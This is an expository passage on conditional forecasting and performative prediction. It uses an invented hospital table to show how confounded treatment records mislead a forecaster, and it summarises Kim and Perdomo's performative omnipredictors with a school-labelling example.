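Historical records do contain actions and their results, so a developer could fit conditional forecasts to them. But people took those actions for reasons, and the reasons may also have affected the outcomes. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill. Extra care lowers the death rate of the severely ill from 90 to 60 per cent and makes no difference to the others, 10 per cent of whom die either way. Doctors gave the care mostly to those who looked worst, and the records don't say how ill each patient was. (The figures are invented.)

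| Patients | Deaths with extra care | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 270 of 450 (60%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Less ill | 5 of 50 (10%) | 45 of 450 (10%) |
| All, as recorded | 275 of 500 (55%) | 90 of 500 (18%) |

A model trained on the bottom row forecasts a 55 per cent death rate with extra care and 18 per cent without it. Both numbers are correct for past patients, whose doctors chose whether to give the care, and a strictly proper scoring rule rewards them. But they don't show what would happen if a hospital decided to give it. Doctors who followed the forecasts would withhold the care from everyone, and 500 of the next 1,000 such patients would die, compared with 350 if everyone received it.

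As in the radiotherapy example, retraining would not correct this mistake, because no new patients would receive the treatment. The forecast without care would rise to 50 per cent, still below the 55 per cent forecast with it. Competition would not help either. Two models trained on these records would both report 55 and 18 per cent, and neither would gain by disagreeing, because neither has information showing that the forecasts are wrong.

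If the records included severity, a model could give separate forecasts for each group and the problem would disappear. Otherwise, the hospital needs some patients whose treatment did not depend on how ill they looked. This is the second condition for separation, that no hidden factor influences both action and outcome. Boeken and colleagues assume it holds when they analyse payment by the user's utility.

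### One predictor for many goals

Even when a conditional forecaster is correct, its users must still choose a goal. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) studies cases where a forecast or decision about one person affects that person's outcome but not their recorded features. Its model estimates the probability of the outcome for each person under each possible decision. A user can then choose a goal and calculate the best decision without retraining the model.

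For example, suppose a pupil has a 60 per cent chance of graduating if the school labels them low-risk, and an 80 per cent chance if it labels them high-risk and provides tutoring. The table gives the expected loss for three goals (lower is better).

| Goal | Low-risk label | High-risk label | Best label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label that comes true | 0.40 | 0.80 | Low-risk |
| Graduation | 0.40 | 0.20 | High-risk |
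| Graduation, if tutoring costs 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Low-risk |

Because learning every probability exactly may be impossible, Kim and Perdomo set a weaker requirement. They call a model a "performative omnipredictor" if, for every goal in a chosen set, the decisions calculated from it do nearly as well as the best decision rule in a chosen class. They prove that such a model exists and that its size depends only on the goals, the rules, the number of possible decisions and the accuracy required, not on how complicated the real world is. The goals may conflict, as the first two in the table do.

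They also give a method for learning the model without assuming anything about how decisions affect outcomes. But it requires training data with randomly assigned decisions, so that hidden reasons for those decisions can't distort the results. Wisconsin's schools could not have used their ordinary records for this, because a risk score determined each pupil's label.
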